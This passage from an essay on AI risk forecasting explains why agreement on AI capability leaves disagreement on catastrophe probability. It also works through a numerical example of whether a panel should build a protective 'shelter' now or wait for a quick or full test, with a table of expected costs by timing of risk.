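They now agree completely about capability, yet the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe has widened from 18 percentage points to 24. The ratio between the forecasts has fallen from ten to four, and the remaining difference comes entirely from their conditional probabilities of catastrophe, which no capability benchmark tests. Either of them might also have a reason to raise that conditional probability, because an early arrival leaves less time to prepare, but this would need a separate argument.

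The panel's conditional forecasts support the same caution. Its median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if progress to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. If those were the only two scenarios, even a very large change of mind about capability, such as raising the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75%, should only double the risk estimate, from 4% to 8%.

Events also correct forecasts of capability faster than forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives it 20%. If it arrives that year, the outcome will favour the first forecaster by three to one, and if it doesn't, the outcome will favour the second by two to one. But six months without a disaster would barely count against someone who had given it a 10% chance. This is also why the months of structured debate in the institute's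 earlier projects could leave forecasts of catastrophe almost unchanged.

When a forecaster turns out to be right about AI capability, her forecasts of capability deserve more weight. Her forecasts of risk also deserve more weight, but only the part that concerns when powerful AI will arrive.

### Acting before the forecast settles

Whoever controls the shelter budget can't wait for forecasters to stop revising. Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a shelter costing 5 units would prevent all of it. The panel gives a one-in-three chance that A's reading of the evidence is right and the risk is 20%, and a two-in-three chance that B's is right and the risk is 2%. Its forecast is therefore 8%.

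If B is right, building the shelter costs 5 units to avoid an expected loss of 2, so a false alarm wastes 3. A missed warning wastes 15, because if A is right, not building saves 5 units but leaves an expected loss of 20. A forecast of 8% is above the shelter's 5% threshold, so the panel should build if it has to choose today.

It may do better to learn more first. Suppose it can order a three-month test that identifies the right reading 80% of the time, or a twelve-month test that always does:

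1. The full test leads the panel to build only if A is right. The expected cost is 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 2, or 3.0 units.
2. The quick test has a 13% chance of causing a false alarm and a 7% chance of causing a missed warning. These errors add 0.13 × 3 + 0.07 × 15, or about 1.4 units, for a total of 4.4.
3. While the panel waits, it has no shelter. If a share w of the whole risk falls within the waiting period, waiting adds 6.7w units for the full test and 5.6w for the quick one.

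Step 3 counts only cases in which the panel would go on to build, because step 1 or 2 already includes the risk in the others. It also ignores the small saving on the shelter if the catastrophe comes first. The best choice depends on how much of the risk falls in the first year, assuming that it is spread evenly within that year:

| Share of the risk in the first year | Build now | Quick test | Full test |
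|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 5.2 | 7.0 |

The panel estimates the total risk at 8% in every row, but the decision changes with how soon the danger comes. A revision of dates like the one in November 2026 can therefore justify acting on a rough forecast even if the total risk stays the same. It strengthens the case for acting quickly only to the extent that people believe it, and a panel that built a shelter after every noisy measurement would waste money on many false alarms.

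Two members might agree on the 8% but disagree about timing. A member who thinks 60% of the risk falls in the first year will want to build now, while one who thinks only 10% does will want the full test. Suppose the panel considers them equally likely to be right. Because the costs rise in proportion to the first-year share, the panel can use the average, 35%. At that share, building now costs 5.0 units, the full test 5.3 and the quick test 4.9. The panel should therefore order the quick test by a narrow margin, although neither member would have chosen it alone.
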